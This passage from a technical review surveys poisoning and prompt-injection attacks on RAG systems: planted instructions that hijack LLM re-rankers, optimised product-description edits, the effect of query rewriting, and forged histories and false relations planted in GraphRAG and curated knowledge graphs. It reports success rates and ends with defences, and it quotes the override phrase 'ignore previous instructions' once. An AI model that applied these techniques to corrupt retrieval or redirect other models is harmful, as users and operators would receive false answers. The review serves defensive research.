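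A better relevance model would not close this gap, because a cross-encoder, like vector and keyword search, does not check whether a passage is true. Developers train it on questions paired with passages that do or do not answer them, and a false answer can look as good as a true one. Nie and colleagues note that re-rankers favour coherent passages that contain an answer. An attacker can write such a passage, while a legitimate document may mention the correct answer in the middle of a paragraph about something else.

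A language model used as a re-ranker might be able to use its training data to recognise a false claim, but it is prompted only to judge relevance. A re-ranker built to detect poisoned documents would need some other signal, such as whether independent sources agree.

### Instructions addressed to the re-ranker

*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng et al., 2025) tested whether a passage could take over a language model's ranking decision through two kinds of planted instruction. Objective hijacking replaces the task, so the model looks for a marker in the text instead of judging relevance. Criteria hijacking keeps the ranking task but redefines "relevant" so that the attacker's passage qualifies. Objective hijacking works best when the attacker knows the ranking format, which criteria hijacking doesn't require.

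The passages came from TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020, two collections of web-search queries with human relevance grades. The researchers gave the models two or four passages at a time and added the instruction to a less relevant one. An attack succeeded if the model then chose that passage or ranked it first. Success rates often exceeded 99% for the strongest models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini.

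*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments and added more models. The next table gives some of the attack success rates on the 2019 collection, with the instruction at the end of the passage. Most model names include the size in billions of parameters (B). Flan-T5-XL's doesn't, but it has three billion.

| Model | Pairwise, objective | Pairwise, criteria | Setwise, objective | Setwise, criteria | Listwise, criteria |
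|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 4% | 3% | 6% | 5% | No valid output |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 8% | 87% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 95% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 71% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The pairwise and setwise results were on average within six percentage points of the originals. The table leaves out listwise objective hijacking because the original instruction contained an error that produced invalid outputs, and Yin and colleagues excluded the corrected version from their later analyses. The reproduction also strengthens the evidence for one original figure. Qian and colleagues' 98% for listwise criteria hijacking of Gemma-3-27B came from only 293 valid outputs, whereas Yin and colleagues obtained 99% from 4,077.

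Qian and colleagues concluded that the position of the instruction hardly matters. Yin and colleagues found that this holds for most models in pairwise ranking, but criteria hijacking of Qwen3-32B fell from 95% to 58% when the instruction came first. In setwise ranking, instructions at the end were often 10 to 20 percentage points more effective.

### What the success rates mean for a real search

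Both teams also measured the effect on a full ranking. Yin and colleagues took the top 100 BM25 results for each query and had each model re-rank them in the setwise format. With Llama-3.3-70B, objective hijacking at the end of passages cut nDCG, the ranking-quality score, from 0.729 to 0.074. This was far worse than the 0.506 that BM25 scored without re-ranking.

Every irrelevant candidate in this experiment contained the planted instruction, which Yin and colleagues admit an attacker could rarely arrange. Most attackers of a RAG system also don't need the effect the experiment measures, because getting one planted passage into the prompt may be enough. The tests with one attacked passage among four are closer to that situation, but they skip the first search and use far fewer candidates than a real re-ranker would.

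A small test on real web pages gave much weaker results. Qian and colleagues collected Google's top ten pages for each of ten queries and added an instruction to the page that the model had ranked last. Out of a possible nine places, the page rose by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 with Llama-3-8B and 0.8 to 2.3 with Llama-3-70B, depending on the wording of the ranking prompt.

The length of the pages may explain part of this. Across the specialised collections that Yin and colleagues tested, attacks worked best on the one with the shortest documents, which averaged 50 words. They reason that an instruction has more influence in a short text because it makes up more of the text. If this is right, RAG systems are more exposed than web search engines that re-rank whole pages, because RAG systems cut documents into short passages.

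### Which models resisted

Larger models were generally easier to hijack, probably because they are better at following instructions, including planted ones. However, pairwise criteria hijacking succeeded 75% of the time against Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of its family, and 3% of the time against Qwen3-1.7B. The larger Llama model was also more robust in the web-page test. Some resistance comes from poor ranking ability. Attacks on Gemma-3-1B mostly failed, but its rankings were worse than BM25's even without an attack.

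Flan-T5, an older model family from Google, was the clear exception, as it resisted the attacks and still ranked results well. Flan-T5-XL scored an nDCG of 0.695 without an attack and between 0.691 and 0.714 with one. The best model in the study, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.746 without an attack but no more than 0.247 with one.

Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the output. The other models read and write in a single left-to-right pass. Yin and colleagues think the architecture explains the resistance, perhaps because a left-to-right model gives more weight to instructions near the end of the prompt. But Flan-T5 was the only encoder-decoder family they tested, and it differs from the others in age and training. It also failed to produce valid listwise rankings, which suggests that it may just be less likely to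 follow unfamiliar instructions.

A re-ranker only has to rank, so an operator could accept this limitation. Using Flan-T5-XL instead of Qwen3-14B would lower nDCG by about 0.05, and a cross-encoder would avoid planted instructions altogether. Neither study tested pointwise ranking or any model newer than 2025, and newer models may be better at ignoring instructions inside documents.

### Promotion without an obvious instruction

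A human reader can easily spot the planted instructions in these experiments. Other attacks use an optimiser to find wording that looks like ordinary text but raises an item's rank. They mostly target product search, where a seller controls an item's description and wants a language model to list that item first.

*StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tunes a short addition to a product description to achieve a high rank, fluent wording and few promotional words together. In lists of ten products, the paper reports average ranks between 1.5 and 2.5 on four models of seven or eight billion parameters. Overtly promotional words appeared in 10% to 43% of the final texts, compared with 60% to 73% for an earlier attack that used a language model to write the additions.

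Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, could not reproduce those ranks. They tested StealthRank on the same product data and models, with the products in random order, and the 12 average ranks they report for it have a mean of 5.7, compared with 5.5 for a product placed at random. They attribute the difference to the original evaluation, which they say always put the target product last in the input, but Tang and colleagues describe using random positions. The disagreement is odd because the two papers share an author. Another possible cause is that Tang and colleagues selected the texts that had achieved the best ranks, which would favour lucky ones. In one of their examples, changing one word moved a product from first place to being left out of the answer.

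Xing and colleagues' own attack, Rank Anything First, builds the added text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, balancing rank against readability at each step. Its mean rank in the same tests was 3.7, and it remained effective when they tuned the text on one small open model and used it on others. It did not carry over to GPT-5.1, a much larger commercial model, where its mean rank of 5.76 was slightly worse than random placement, although Xing and colleagues describe this result as partial effectiveness.

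*Can It Reach the Generator?* compared both kinds of attack on one re-ranker, Qwen3-8B, which ranked ten products listwise. The researchers edited the product that the model had placed tenth and left the other nine unchanged. Criteria hijacking, taken from Qian and colleagues, raised the edited product to an average rank of 3.8. StealthRank, Rank Anything First and an older token-based attack left it between 9.2 and 9.4, even though the researchers had tuned all three on the target model. These figures cover re-ranking alone, and an edit can also stop the first search from retrieving the document.

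On current evidence, the less visible attacks are therefore much weaker, and the most readable of them start to resemble ordinary false claims. In one example from Xing and colleagues, the optimiser promoted a book by adding that it had won a Pulitzer Prize.

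## What changes when the system rewrites the question before searching?

*MIRAGE* (2025) points out that black-box PoisonedRAG and a related attack, HijackRAG, open each planted text with the exact question they target. This helps the attacker only if the system searches with similar wording, and many systems don't. Users write short, vague or misspelled questions, so a language model first rewrites the question into a query that should retrieve better results. The planted text then has to match a query that neither the user nor the attacker wrote.

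### Four ways to rewrite one question

Suppose a user wants to know who ran OpenAI when it released ChatGPT. The table shows what four common methods might search for.

| Method | What the system searches for |
|---|---|
| HyDE | An invented passage: "OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when Sam Altman was its chief executive." |
| Multi-query search | "Who was OpenAI's CEO when ChatGPT launched?", "head of OpenAI at ChatGPT release" and other versions |
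| Decomposition | "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" and "Who has led OpenAI, and when?" |
| Conversational rewriting | "Who ran OpenAI when it released ChatGPT?", after the user typed only "Who ran it then?" |

In HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings), a language model uses its training data to write a passage answering the question, the embedding model converts that passage into a vector, and the retriever looks for real passages with similar vectors. The idea is that a passage containing the answer resembles other such passages more than it resembles the question. Errors in the invented passage are tolerable because the system uses it only for the search and gives the generator real passages.

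Multi-query search runs one search for each version of the question and merges the results. Decomposition also runs several searches, but each covers a different part of the question. Conversational rewriting usually produces a single query, replacing words like "it" and "then" with what they refer to earlier in the dialogue.

### Worse matches, but more of them

Rewriting has two opposing effects on a planted text. A text tuned to one wording may miss a query with another wording, but several queries give it several chances. Let p be the chance that the text reaches the top-K for one rewritten query. If the n queries are independent, the chance that it misses all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one query retrieves it is:

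exposure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a planted text reaches the top-K 95% of the time for the original question but only 30% of the time for a rewritten one. Replacing the question with one rewrite reduces exposure to 30%. Replacing it with four rewrites gives 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, so most of the protection is lost. If the system also searches with the original question and keeps everything it finds, exposure rises to about 99%, which is higher than without rewriting.

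The queries are not independent, because they are about the same thing and usually share the same rare words. In the extreme case, 30% of planted texts match every rewrite and the rest match none, so exposure stays at 30% however many queries the system runs. Paraphrases probably fall somewhere between 30% and 76%. Sub-questions have less in common, but a text about OpenAI's chief executive is unlikely to match a query about a release date, so p also differs between queries. An attacker who can guess the sub-questions could plant a separate text for each.

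The attacker's chance of success also depends on how the system merges the results. A plain union keeps every passage that any query retrieves, so the planted text needs only one hit. Reciprocal rank fusion favours repeated hits, as it does in hybrid search. With five results per query, even last place on two lists (2/65, or 0.031) scores higher than first place on only one (1/61, or 0.016). If enough legitimate passages appear on two lists to fill the prompt, the planted text needs at least two hits. With four independent queries and p at 30%, the chance of at least two hits is 35%, compared with 76% for at least one. But fusion helps a planted text that matches every version of the question.

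Rewriting the question gives legitimate passages the same extra chances of being retrieved as false ones, so exposure alone doesn't determine the risk. A decomposed question may retrieve a correct passage that the original missed, making the generator less likely to rely on a false one.

### What decomposition did to existing attacks

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark included RQ-RAG, which decides whether a question needs retrieval, splits it into sub-questions and resolves ambiguities. They tested it with the planted texts written for basic RAG. The table shows results for the Natural Questions dataset. JamInject, one of the attacks listed, plants an instruction to refuse the question.

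| Attack | Basic RAG: attack succeeded | Basic RAG: correct answer | RQ-RAG: attack succeeded | RQ-RAG: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 62% | 27% | 70% | 26% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 4% | 73% | 14% |
| Planted instruction to give a false answer | 94% | 2% | 71% | 17% |
| JamInject | 85% | 15% | 2% | 59% |

As PoisonedRAG's success rate rose from 62% under basic RAG to 70% under RQ-RAG, the share of answers that were neither correct nor the attacker's fell from 11% to 4%, and the share of correct answers barely changed. Extra chances to retrieve poisoned texts can explain little of the rise, because PoisonedRAG texts already filled 4.8 of basic RAG's five slots. The reason may instead be that RQ-RAG gives a definite answer more often. The results on the corpus with five added correct passages per question fit this explanation. Moving from basic RAG to RQ-RAG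 there raised both PoisonedRAG's success rate, from 11% to 24%, and the share of correct answers, from 65% to 73%.

With RQ-RAG, JamInject's success fell from 85% to 2%, but only 59% of the answers were correct. In the remaining 39%, the system gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. An attacker who wanted to make the system useless would have partly succeeded, even though the benchmark counts those cases as failed attacks. RQ-RAG may also be less accurate without an attack. It correctly answered 77% of the questions used for Phantom, compared with 99% for basic RAG, which never retrieved Phantom's planted texts.

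It is unclear why refusal instructions lost so much more of their effect than false claims. Decomposition may explain it, because a refusal on one sub-question need not stop the system from answering the others, while a false fact can still be used in the final answer. The answering model may also matter. RQ-RAG's developers trained a language model to refine queries, and if that model also wrote the answers, it may have been less likely than GPT-4o-mini to follow an instruction to refuse. The benchmark doesn't report how many planted texts RQ-RAG retrieved, so its results cannot separate the effect of decomposition from the other changes.

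### Questions that depend on a conversation

Zhang and colleagues also tested conversational rewriting. A language model turned each target question into a five-turn dialogue whose last turn asked the same thing in different words, with pronouns in place of the key names. The system rewrote that turn as a standalone query and retrieved five passages. It then gave the generator the passages, the dialogue history and the user's last turn as originally worded. The next table compares this setup with basic RAG. Both used GPT-4o-mini as the generator. The slot counts again come from the F1 scores.

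| Attack | Success: basic RAG | Success: conversation | Poisoned slots: basic RAG | Poisoned slots: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 62% | 44% | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 48% | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Planted instruction to give a false answer | 94% | 17% | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| JamInject | 85% | 47% | 3.8 | 2.1 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to query rewriting, which makes the planted texts harder to retrieve. This can only be part of the explanation, because planted instructions still filled about half of the slots but succeeded on just 17% of questions. Each planted instruction applied to one particular question. The user's last turn no longer contained that question in recognisable form, so the model may not have treated the instruction as relevant.

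The dialogue may also have helped the model. The language model that wrote each conversation had access to the correct answer, and its prompt included no instruction to keep that answer out of the assistant's earlier replies. If the answer appeared there, the generator could repeat it without relying on the retrieved passages. A real conversation would offer this protection only if the system had already answered correctly. If an earlier answer was false, the rewriting model could copy the false name into the next query, making false passages that contain that name easier to retrieve.

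The system also worked poorly in some cases where attacks rarely succeeded. With GPT-4.1, planted instructions succeeded on 4% of questions, but the system answered only 10% correctly. In the refusal tests, Phantom and another trigger attack, BadRAG, were each counted as succeeding on 20% of questions with GPT-4o-mini, although the system retrieved none of their planted texts. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 73% for Phantom and 69% for BadRAG. The conversational setup evidently caused many refusals by itself, so JamInject's 47% probably overstates the attack's effect.

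### Planted texts that survive a paraphrase

A simpler experiment in the same benchmark shows the effect of rewording alone more clearly. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each question once, and the system used the paraphrase for both the search and the answer. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate stayed at 62%, the rate for planted instructions went from 94% to 93%, and JamInject's rose from 85% to 88%. Only AgentPoison's fell sharply, from 99% to 48%. That attack depends on a specially tuned trigger string in the user's question, which a paraphrase is likely to alter. For the other attacks, the paraphrase was evidently close enough to the original question for them to keep working.

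*InceptionRAG* tested this more directly, with an attack that splits a falsehood between two documents. For a question about how many episodes are in season 4 of *Chicago Fire*, one planted text says that season 4 of an invented series, *Seattle Fire*, has 26 episodes. The other says that the two series have the same number of episodes in season 4. Neither text states the false answer about *Chicago Fire*, but a model that reads both can infer it. Each text also includes the expected question, its keywords, and a short statement meant to make the claim look authoritative.

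This attack succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions queries with two planted texts, ten retrieved passages, and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the generator. PoisonedRAG, also limited to two texts, succeeded on 32%. An attack counted as successful if the output contained the false answer or a listed paraphrase of it.

The researchers then had a language model write five versions of each question, without changing the planted texts. With Contriever as the retriever, both texts still reached the top ten every time on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 99.8% of the time on MS-MARCO. This is strong evidence that paraphrasing does not stop an attacker who knows roughly what users will ask, so multi-query search would offer little protection, even with rank fusion.

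The rewrites were mild, however. The model had to preserve the exact meaning, and all five versions in the published example kept "Chicago Fire" and some form of "episode". A decomposed question or an invented HyDE passage can differ much more from the original question. The test also covered only retrieval. To reach 88% success, the attacker tried up to 25 variations of the authoritative statements for each question and kept one that produced the false answer; without this step, success was 50%. A variation chosen for one wording may fail with another, so rewriting could lower the success rate even if it does not affect retrieval.

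Attackers can also prepare for more than one wording. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) describes a test in which an optimiser groups similar queries, tunes one 50-token text to each group and then checks whether new queries retrieve any of the texts. The attack in *MIRAGE* requires no prior knowledge of users' queries. Rewriting hinders attacks like these much less, because they don't depend on a single phrasing.

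### What happens when HyDE guesses wrong

No published attack appears to target HyDE specifically, but research on ordinary changes in wording gives some idea of how it might fail. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions to be less formal, harder to read or more polite, added typos to some, and translated others into Afrikaans and back. They then tested HyDE on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, with the ModernBERT embedding model as the retriever.

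HyDE improved retrieval by an average of 2.6% on the restyled and misspelled questions, but worsened it by 5.4% on the original questions and by 11% on the translated ones. The original questions were already clear, so the invented passage added little and could introduce mistakes. Translation can garble names. In one of the paper's examples, from another dataset, it turned the ship HMS Blankney into "HMS Blankey". A model writing a passage about a garbled name may describe the wrong thing, and the system then searches with that description.

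None of these questions involved an attacker, but an attacker could plausibly exploit the same weakness. If the invented passage wrongly names someone other than Sam Altman as the person who ran OpenAI, its vector may move closer to planted passages that make the same false claim. An attacker could ask a widely used model the target question, note its wrong answer and plant text that repeats it. This is an inference, and the effect might be small, because two passages that differ only in a name often have similar vectors.

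A correct guess should instead bring the search slightly closer to legitimate passages. HyDE may therefore make poisoning harder for questions about famous facts, which the model can already answer, and easier for questions about obscure ones. An experiment could test this by running the same planted texts with and without HyDE and comparing the results separately for correct and incorrect guesses.

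## How can a knowledge graph built from documents be poisoned?

GraphRAG searches a knowledge graph, a network of entities (such as people and companies) joined by relations (such as "leads"). A language model builds this graph from the corpus before anyone asks a question. The graph helps with questions whose answers are spread across several documents. It also adds a step between a planted document and the prompt, because what the document contributes to the graph depends on what the model extracts from it.

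### A graph from three sentences

Suppose the corpus contains only these sentences:

1. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in 2022.
2. Altman was born in Chicago.
3. Sam Altman studied at Stanford University.

The system splits the corpus into chunks, here one per sentence. A language model extracts the entities and relations from every chunk and writes a short description of each. The first sentence gives two relations (Altman leads OpenAI, and OpenAI released ChatGPT), and the others give one each. The system then merges duplicates, so "Altman" and "Sam Altman" become one node. This joins the pieces into a single graph of five entities and four relations.

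Next, a clustering algorithm groups closely connected entities into communities. Altman, Chicago and Stanford would probably form one community, and OpenAI and ChatGPT another. The language model then writes a summary of each community.

Local search answers questions about particular things, such as "Where was the head of OpenAI born?" The system compares the question's vector with the vectors of the entity descriptions and selects the closest entities, probably OpenAI and Sam Altman. It adds their relations, community summaries and related text chunks to the prompt. The generator can then use the facts that Altman heads OpenAI and that he was born in Chicago to answer the question. When there are too many relations to fit, the system first includes those that join two selected entities, then those whose entities have the most links.

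Global search answers broad questions, such as "What are these documents mainly about?" It ranks the community summaries by their relevance to the question and answers from the highest-ranked ones.

Other systems retrieve from a curated graph that people edit directly, such as Wikidata. It stores facts as triples, such as (Sam Altman, born in, Chicago). An attacker has to insert a false triple into this kind of graph, whereas an attacker of GraphRAG plants ordinary text and relies on the language model to extract the false relation from it.

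### Why ordinary poisoned texts do worse

In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the black-box PoisonedRAG attack on basic RAG and two graph designs, Microsoft's GraphRAG and a lighter variant called LightRAG. The attack attaches a false answer to a copy of the question. They used about 300 questions from each of four datasets. MuSiQue is a public set of questions that require several linked facts, and the other three are similar sets on geography, medicine and cyber-security. The table shows the attack success rates.

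| Dataset | Basic RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88% | 58% | 60% |
| Geography | 72% | 59% | 62% |
| Medicine | 70% | 59% | 57% |
| Cyber-security | 97% | 68% | 63% |

Any wrong answer counted as a success, so the rates may include mistakes that the systems would have made anyway.

Suppose an attacker plants the claim that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was born in Leeds. The language model may omit the claim during extraction, especially if the same chunk contains his real birthplace. If the claim enters the graph, Leeds has one link while Altman has three, so relations involving Altman rank higher.

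In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) add that the copied question, which made the text easy to retrieve, contributes little to the graph because it contains no complete relation to extract. The false answer then tends to form a small, isolated community that ranks low in a search. They argue that planted instructions fail for a similar reason, since "ignore previous instructions" names no entities or relations. But this protection is incomplete because local search also passes on original text chunks, which could still contain the instruction.

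A planted text can reach the prompt and still fail to produce the attacker's answer. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested LightRAG on UK building regulations. With five PoisonedRAG-style texts per question, the answers cited over 99% of the planted texts, but the attack succeeded on only 33 of 150 questions (22%). An attack counted as successful only if, in at least two of three runs, the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. The 22% understates the damage, because the correct value was missing from about 60% of the answers.

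### One false relation, two questions

An attacker can do better by changing a relation that several answers depend on. Suppose the planted texts claim that an invented person, Dana Reed, has replaced Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, and that she was born in Leeds and studied at Oxford. The graph would then contain a second path from OpenAI to a chief executive.

| Question | Original path | Path through the false relation |
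|---|---|---|
| Where was the head of OpenAI born? | OpenAI → Sam Altman → Chicago | OpenAI → Dana Reed → Leeds |
| Which university did OpenAI's chief executive attend? | OpenAI → Sam Altman → Stanford | OpenAI → Dana Reed → Oxford |

The planted texts don't need to contain either question. The same false relation can also corrupt answers to questions about the chief executive's age or previous employer, even if the attacker never thought of those questions. If the graph contains nothing about Reed's age, the system may fail to answer rather than give a false age.

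Liang and colleagues built an attack called GragPoison on this idea. The attacker knows only the target questions and cannot see the corpus or the graph. The attacker uses a language model to break each question into steps and infer which relations the questions share, then targets the relation that affects the most questions, and repeats this targeting until every question is covered.

For each chosen relation, a planted text replaces one entity with another of the same type. The text says the new relation superseded the old one after a certain date and gives an invented reason for the change. Further texts link the false entity to supporting entities, five by default, which are also linked to the original subject. In the example, Reed would have three links without this support, the same number as Altman, and eight with it. The extra links help the false relation rank higher and appear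 in community summaries. Adding three supporting relations raised the success rate by 40% to 60% compared with none.

### How much the shared relation gained

With GPT-4o writing the planted texts, GragPoison succeeded against GraphRAG on 76% to 96% of questions, depending on the dataset, compared with 58% to 68% for PoisonedRAG. GragPoison's success rate against GraphRAG is close to PoisonedRAG's against basic RAG. The paper's headline figure of 98% comes from a test in which the attacker knew the graph.

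GragPoison also needed less text than PoisonedRAG. On the geography questions, it used 104.7 tokens per question, 68% of PoisonedRAG's 154.2, although one passage in the paper describes this as 68% less. On the other datasets, it used 81% to 84% as much. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction depends on finding target questions that share relations.

These figures count any wrong answer as a success. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, GragPoison succeeded on 74% to 95% of questions but needed more text, because each chosen answer had to be linked to the false entity. On MuSiQue and the geography questions, it then used more text than PoisonedRAG. Attacking a shared relation can therefore break many answers with little text, but much of that advantage disappears if the attacker wants to control what each answer says.

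The date was the most important part of the cover story's wording. Removing it lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 18 percentage points, and by 33 on the cyber-security questions. Liang and colleagues chose dates after the generator's training data ended so that the generator would rely less on what it had learned in training.

### Forging a history

Chen and colleagues' KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison) attack extends this cover story into a full history. The attacker can only add text to sources that the system indexes and ask the system questions. The attacker first asks the target question and notes the genuine answer. A language model then writes a sequence of events that begins before the genuine fact, includes it and ends with the false claim as the latest development. Invented sources and background make the sequence more credible. Because the sequence includes the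 genuine fact, the text's relations connect to entities already in the graph, so the false claim is less likely to be in an isolated community.

In the OpenAI example, a KEPo text might describe Altman's appointment, a dispute with the board and then Reed's appointment. The system can retrieve Altman's genuine record and still answer "Dana Reed", because the KEPo text makes that record look out of date.

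Chen and colleagues explain the advantage with conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text Y is after a text X:

perplexity(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to Y, and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. They argue that a false claim fits into the graph more easily when a history makes it less surprising. The derivation is weak evidence for this, because adding predictable text to a surprising claim lowers the average surprise per token even if the claim itself is just as surprising. GraphRAG also doesn't compute perplexity when it builds a graph. Better evidence that the history matters is that removing both halves of it reduced the attack's success rate against LightRAG's local search from 63% to 37% on one dataset.

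The team compared KEPo with three earlier attacks on MuSiQue and on two datasets from GraphRAG-Bench, a benchmark of story and medical questions. GPT-4o judged whether each output supported the attacker's chosen answer. The table shows average success rates across the three datasets. HippoRAG 2 is another graph-based design.

| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
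| Basic RAG | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 46% | 52% | 47% | 62% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40% | 54% | 54% | 72% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33% | 58% | 49% | 65% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27% | 42% | 37% | 50% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 11% | 19% | 11% | 32% |

Every graph design lowered every attack's average success. Even KEPo succeeded less often against GraphRAG than plain PoisonedRAG did against basic RAG. Global search was the hardest to poison, probably because a few planted texts have little influence on a summary of a large community. Its low figures may also be due to its being poorly suited to specific questions like those in MuSiQue. On that dataset, no attack exceeded 11% success against GraphRAG's global search.

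Surprisingly, CorruptRAG matched or beat GragPoison on every graph system in the table, even though its designers wrote it for basic RAG. Both attacks, like KEPo, use the claim that the correct answer is out of date. This claim may matter more than knowing how the graph works. Chen and colleagues also tried linking the planted texts for several target questions into one large false community, but this added only about one or two percentage points on average.

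He's experiments fit this explanation. He registered a prediction that poisoning a shared relation would beat PoisonedRAG-style texts when both attacks used five texts per question. Instead, the shared-relation attack succeeded on 22 of 150 questions and the PoisonedRAG-style texts on 33, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. To isolate the effect of the graph, He had replaced GragPoison's claim of a recent change with a claim about where a rule applies, which removed the part of the cover story that had mattered most in the original experiments.

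He tested the recency claim separately by planting invented notices that a 2026 amendment had changed a building rule. All 18 answers, from three cases, repeated the false value and said it had replaced the original. None met He's criterion for success, because they also gave the genuine value as the earlier rule, but a builder who followed them would still use the wrong measurement.

### Changing words that are already there

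The attacks described so far add new text. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests two attacks that only edit existing documents, as a Wikipedia editor could.

The first, TKPA (Targeted Knowledge Poisoning Attack), changes the answers to chosen questions. The attacker finds an entity that the answer depends on, looks for the community where it has the most influence, and uses a language model to rewrite the most relevant passages. In the example graph, the attacker might change Altman's birthplace in the second sentence. When the operator rebuilds the graph, the false fact enters both the relations and the community summary.

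TKPA succeeded on 93.1% of questions about *The Little Prince*, and on 89.5% and 91.2% of questions about two Wikipedia articles on financial crises. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 69% to 72% of questions about the same texts. Rewriting one passage worked 56% of the time, rewriting two worked 81% of the time, and rewriting three worked 91% of the time. The smallest edit changed 48 words, but edits averaged 155 words for *The Little Prince* and over 300 for each Wikipedia article.

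Wen and colleagues say that the attacker cannot see the graph, but TKPA chooses its target from the entity's links and the length of the community summary. An attacker could estimate these by building a similar graph, but would need most of the corpus. Chen and colleagues left both of Wen's attacks out of their comparison because, in their view, the attacks require full access to the database.

The second attack, UKPA (Universal Knowledge Poisoning Attack), is meant to make the system less accurate on all questions. It changes pronouns and names so that the system fails to merge two mentions of the same entity. If the second example sentence read "The executive was born in Chicago", the system might create a separate node for "the executive". The sentence would still be true, but the graph would no longer connect Altman to Chicago.

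UKPA reduced accuracy from 95% to 50% on GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG, while replacing words with synonyms reduced it only to 85% on both. Changing 60 words in a Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War left only 28% of the original relations in the GraphRAG graph. A language model can extract different relations from the same text on a second run, so the edits may not have caused all of that loss.

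Both attacks need testing on larger corpora. Each test used a single document with 20 to 30 questions, so the fall from 95% to 50% is roughly 9 to 14 answers. In a large corpus, other documents might repeat the original fact or keep two mentions of an entity connected. The claim that UKPA changed less than 0.05% of the text is doubtful. Wen and colleagues count 94,496 words in *The Little Prince*, which has only about 17,000 in English, so they may have counted characters. The true share would then be around 0.2% to 0.3%, still small.

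### Writing straight into a curated graph

Attackers of a curated graph don't have to get their text through an extraction step, but they need permission to edit the graph. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who can see the graph and insert a few triples per question, using only entities and relations already in it. The attacker cannot delete anything, doesn't know the correct answers and has no access to the retriever or the language model.

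An attacker can use a language model to generate plausible wrong answers, then add the missing triples on a path from the question's subject to one of those answers. For example, if the question is which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in, a single false link between Manchester and England can lead the system to answer "United Kingdom".

The team tested four systems on two question-answering benchmarks. Two search for paths through the graph, and the other two select a set of relevant triples. The systems retrieved at least one planted triple for over 90% of the attacked questions, but the models used the planted triples in only about half of their answers to those questions, according to He's review. Zhao and colleagues think the models sometimes rejected false triples because of what they had learned in training. Models that were better at reasoning over graphs were also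 easier to mislead.

Private graphs offer less of this protection, because a model has no independent knowledge of their contents. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a production graph of a software codebase with about 42 million nodes. AI agents query it to find out, for example, which functions call each other. The attacker needs write access, which any logged-in user may have if the agents' tools share one database account.

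In one of the six scenarios, the researchers added three nodes describing a nonexistent function that checks user input before it reaches a database. An agent that had previously been unable to confirm that the code was safe then concluded that the risk of a common database attack "appears to be mitigated". Another scenario only changed the properties of an existing node.

Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each tested 30 times with a direct question about the planted security claims, accepted the false data in all 269 valid trials. With open-ended questions, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%. The 100% acceptance rate applies to moderately sophisticated fabrications, and cruder ones could fail completely. An agent whose only source is the graph has no way to discover that a plausible record is false, so the result doesn't show that the models reasoned badly.

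Read-only access prevented the agents' tools from changing the graph. Letting agents compare the graph with other data sources reduced acceptance from 100% to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model. A stronger warning in the system prompt had no effect.

### Checking the text or tracing its source

Most defences tested against GraphRAG attacks look for something suspicious in the question or the text, and they performed poorly. Paraphrasing the question lowered GragPoison's success rate by at most three percentage points and KEPo's by less than one, which is unsurprising because a paraphrased question still leads to the same entities. Filtering out suspicious prompts also lowered KEPo's success rate by less than one point, probably because a false history contains no commands to detect.

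Liang and colleagues found that perplexity was almost useless for identifying texts that GPT-4o had written. Allowing the generator to use its own knowledge lowered GragPoison's success rate by one to six points. Comparing the reasoning in three separate answers stopped about 10% of attacks on the geography and medical questions but did not work on the cyber-security questions. The detectors that Wen and colleagues tried also missed nearly all the edited passages.

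Information about a text's source was more useful. Liang and colleagues labelled each planted text with a trust score of three out of five and each clean text with five out of five. GragPoison's success on MuSiQue fell from 89% to 46%. This is close to a best case for the defence, because the researchers knew which texts they had planted.

He tested a stricter rule that ranked text chunks from documents outside an official list so low that they did not reach the prompt. It was the only one of three defences that worked well on its own against the shared-relation attack on LightRAG.

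| Defence | Attack succeeded | Correct answers to attacked questions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 42% | 0% |
| Filter chunks by source | 2% | 86% | 0% |
| Check relations against a table of official values | 17% | 45% | 0% |
| Check answers against cited text | 5% | 5% | 72% |

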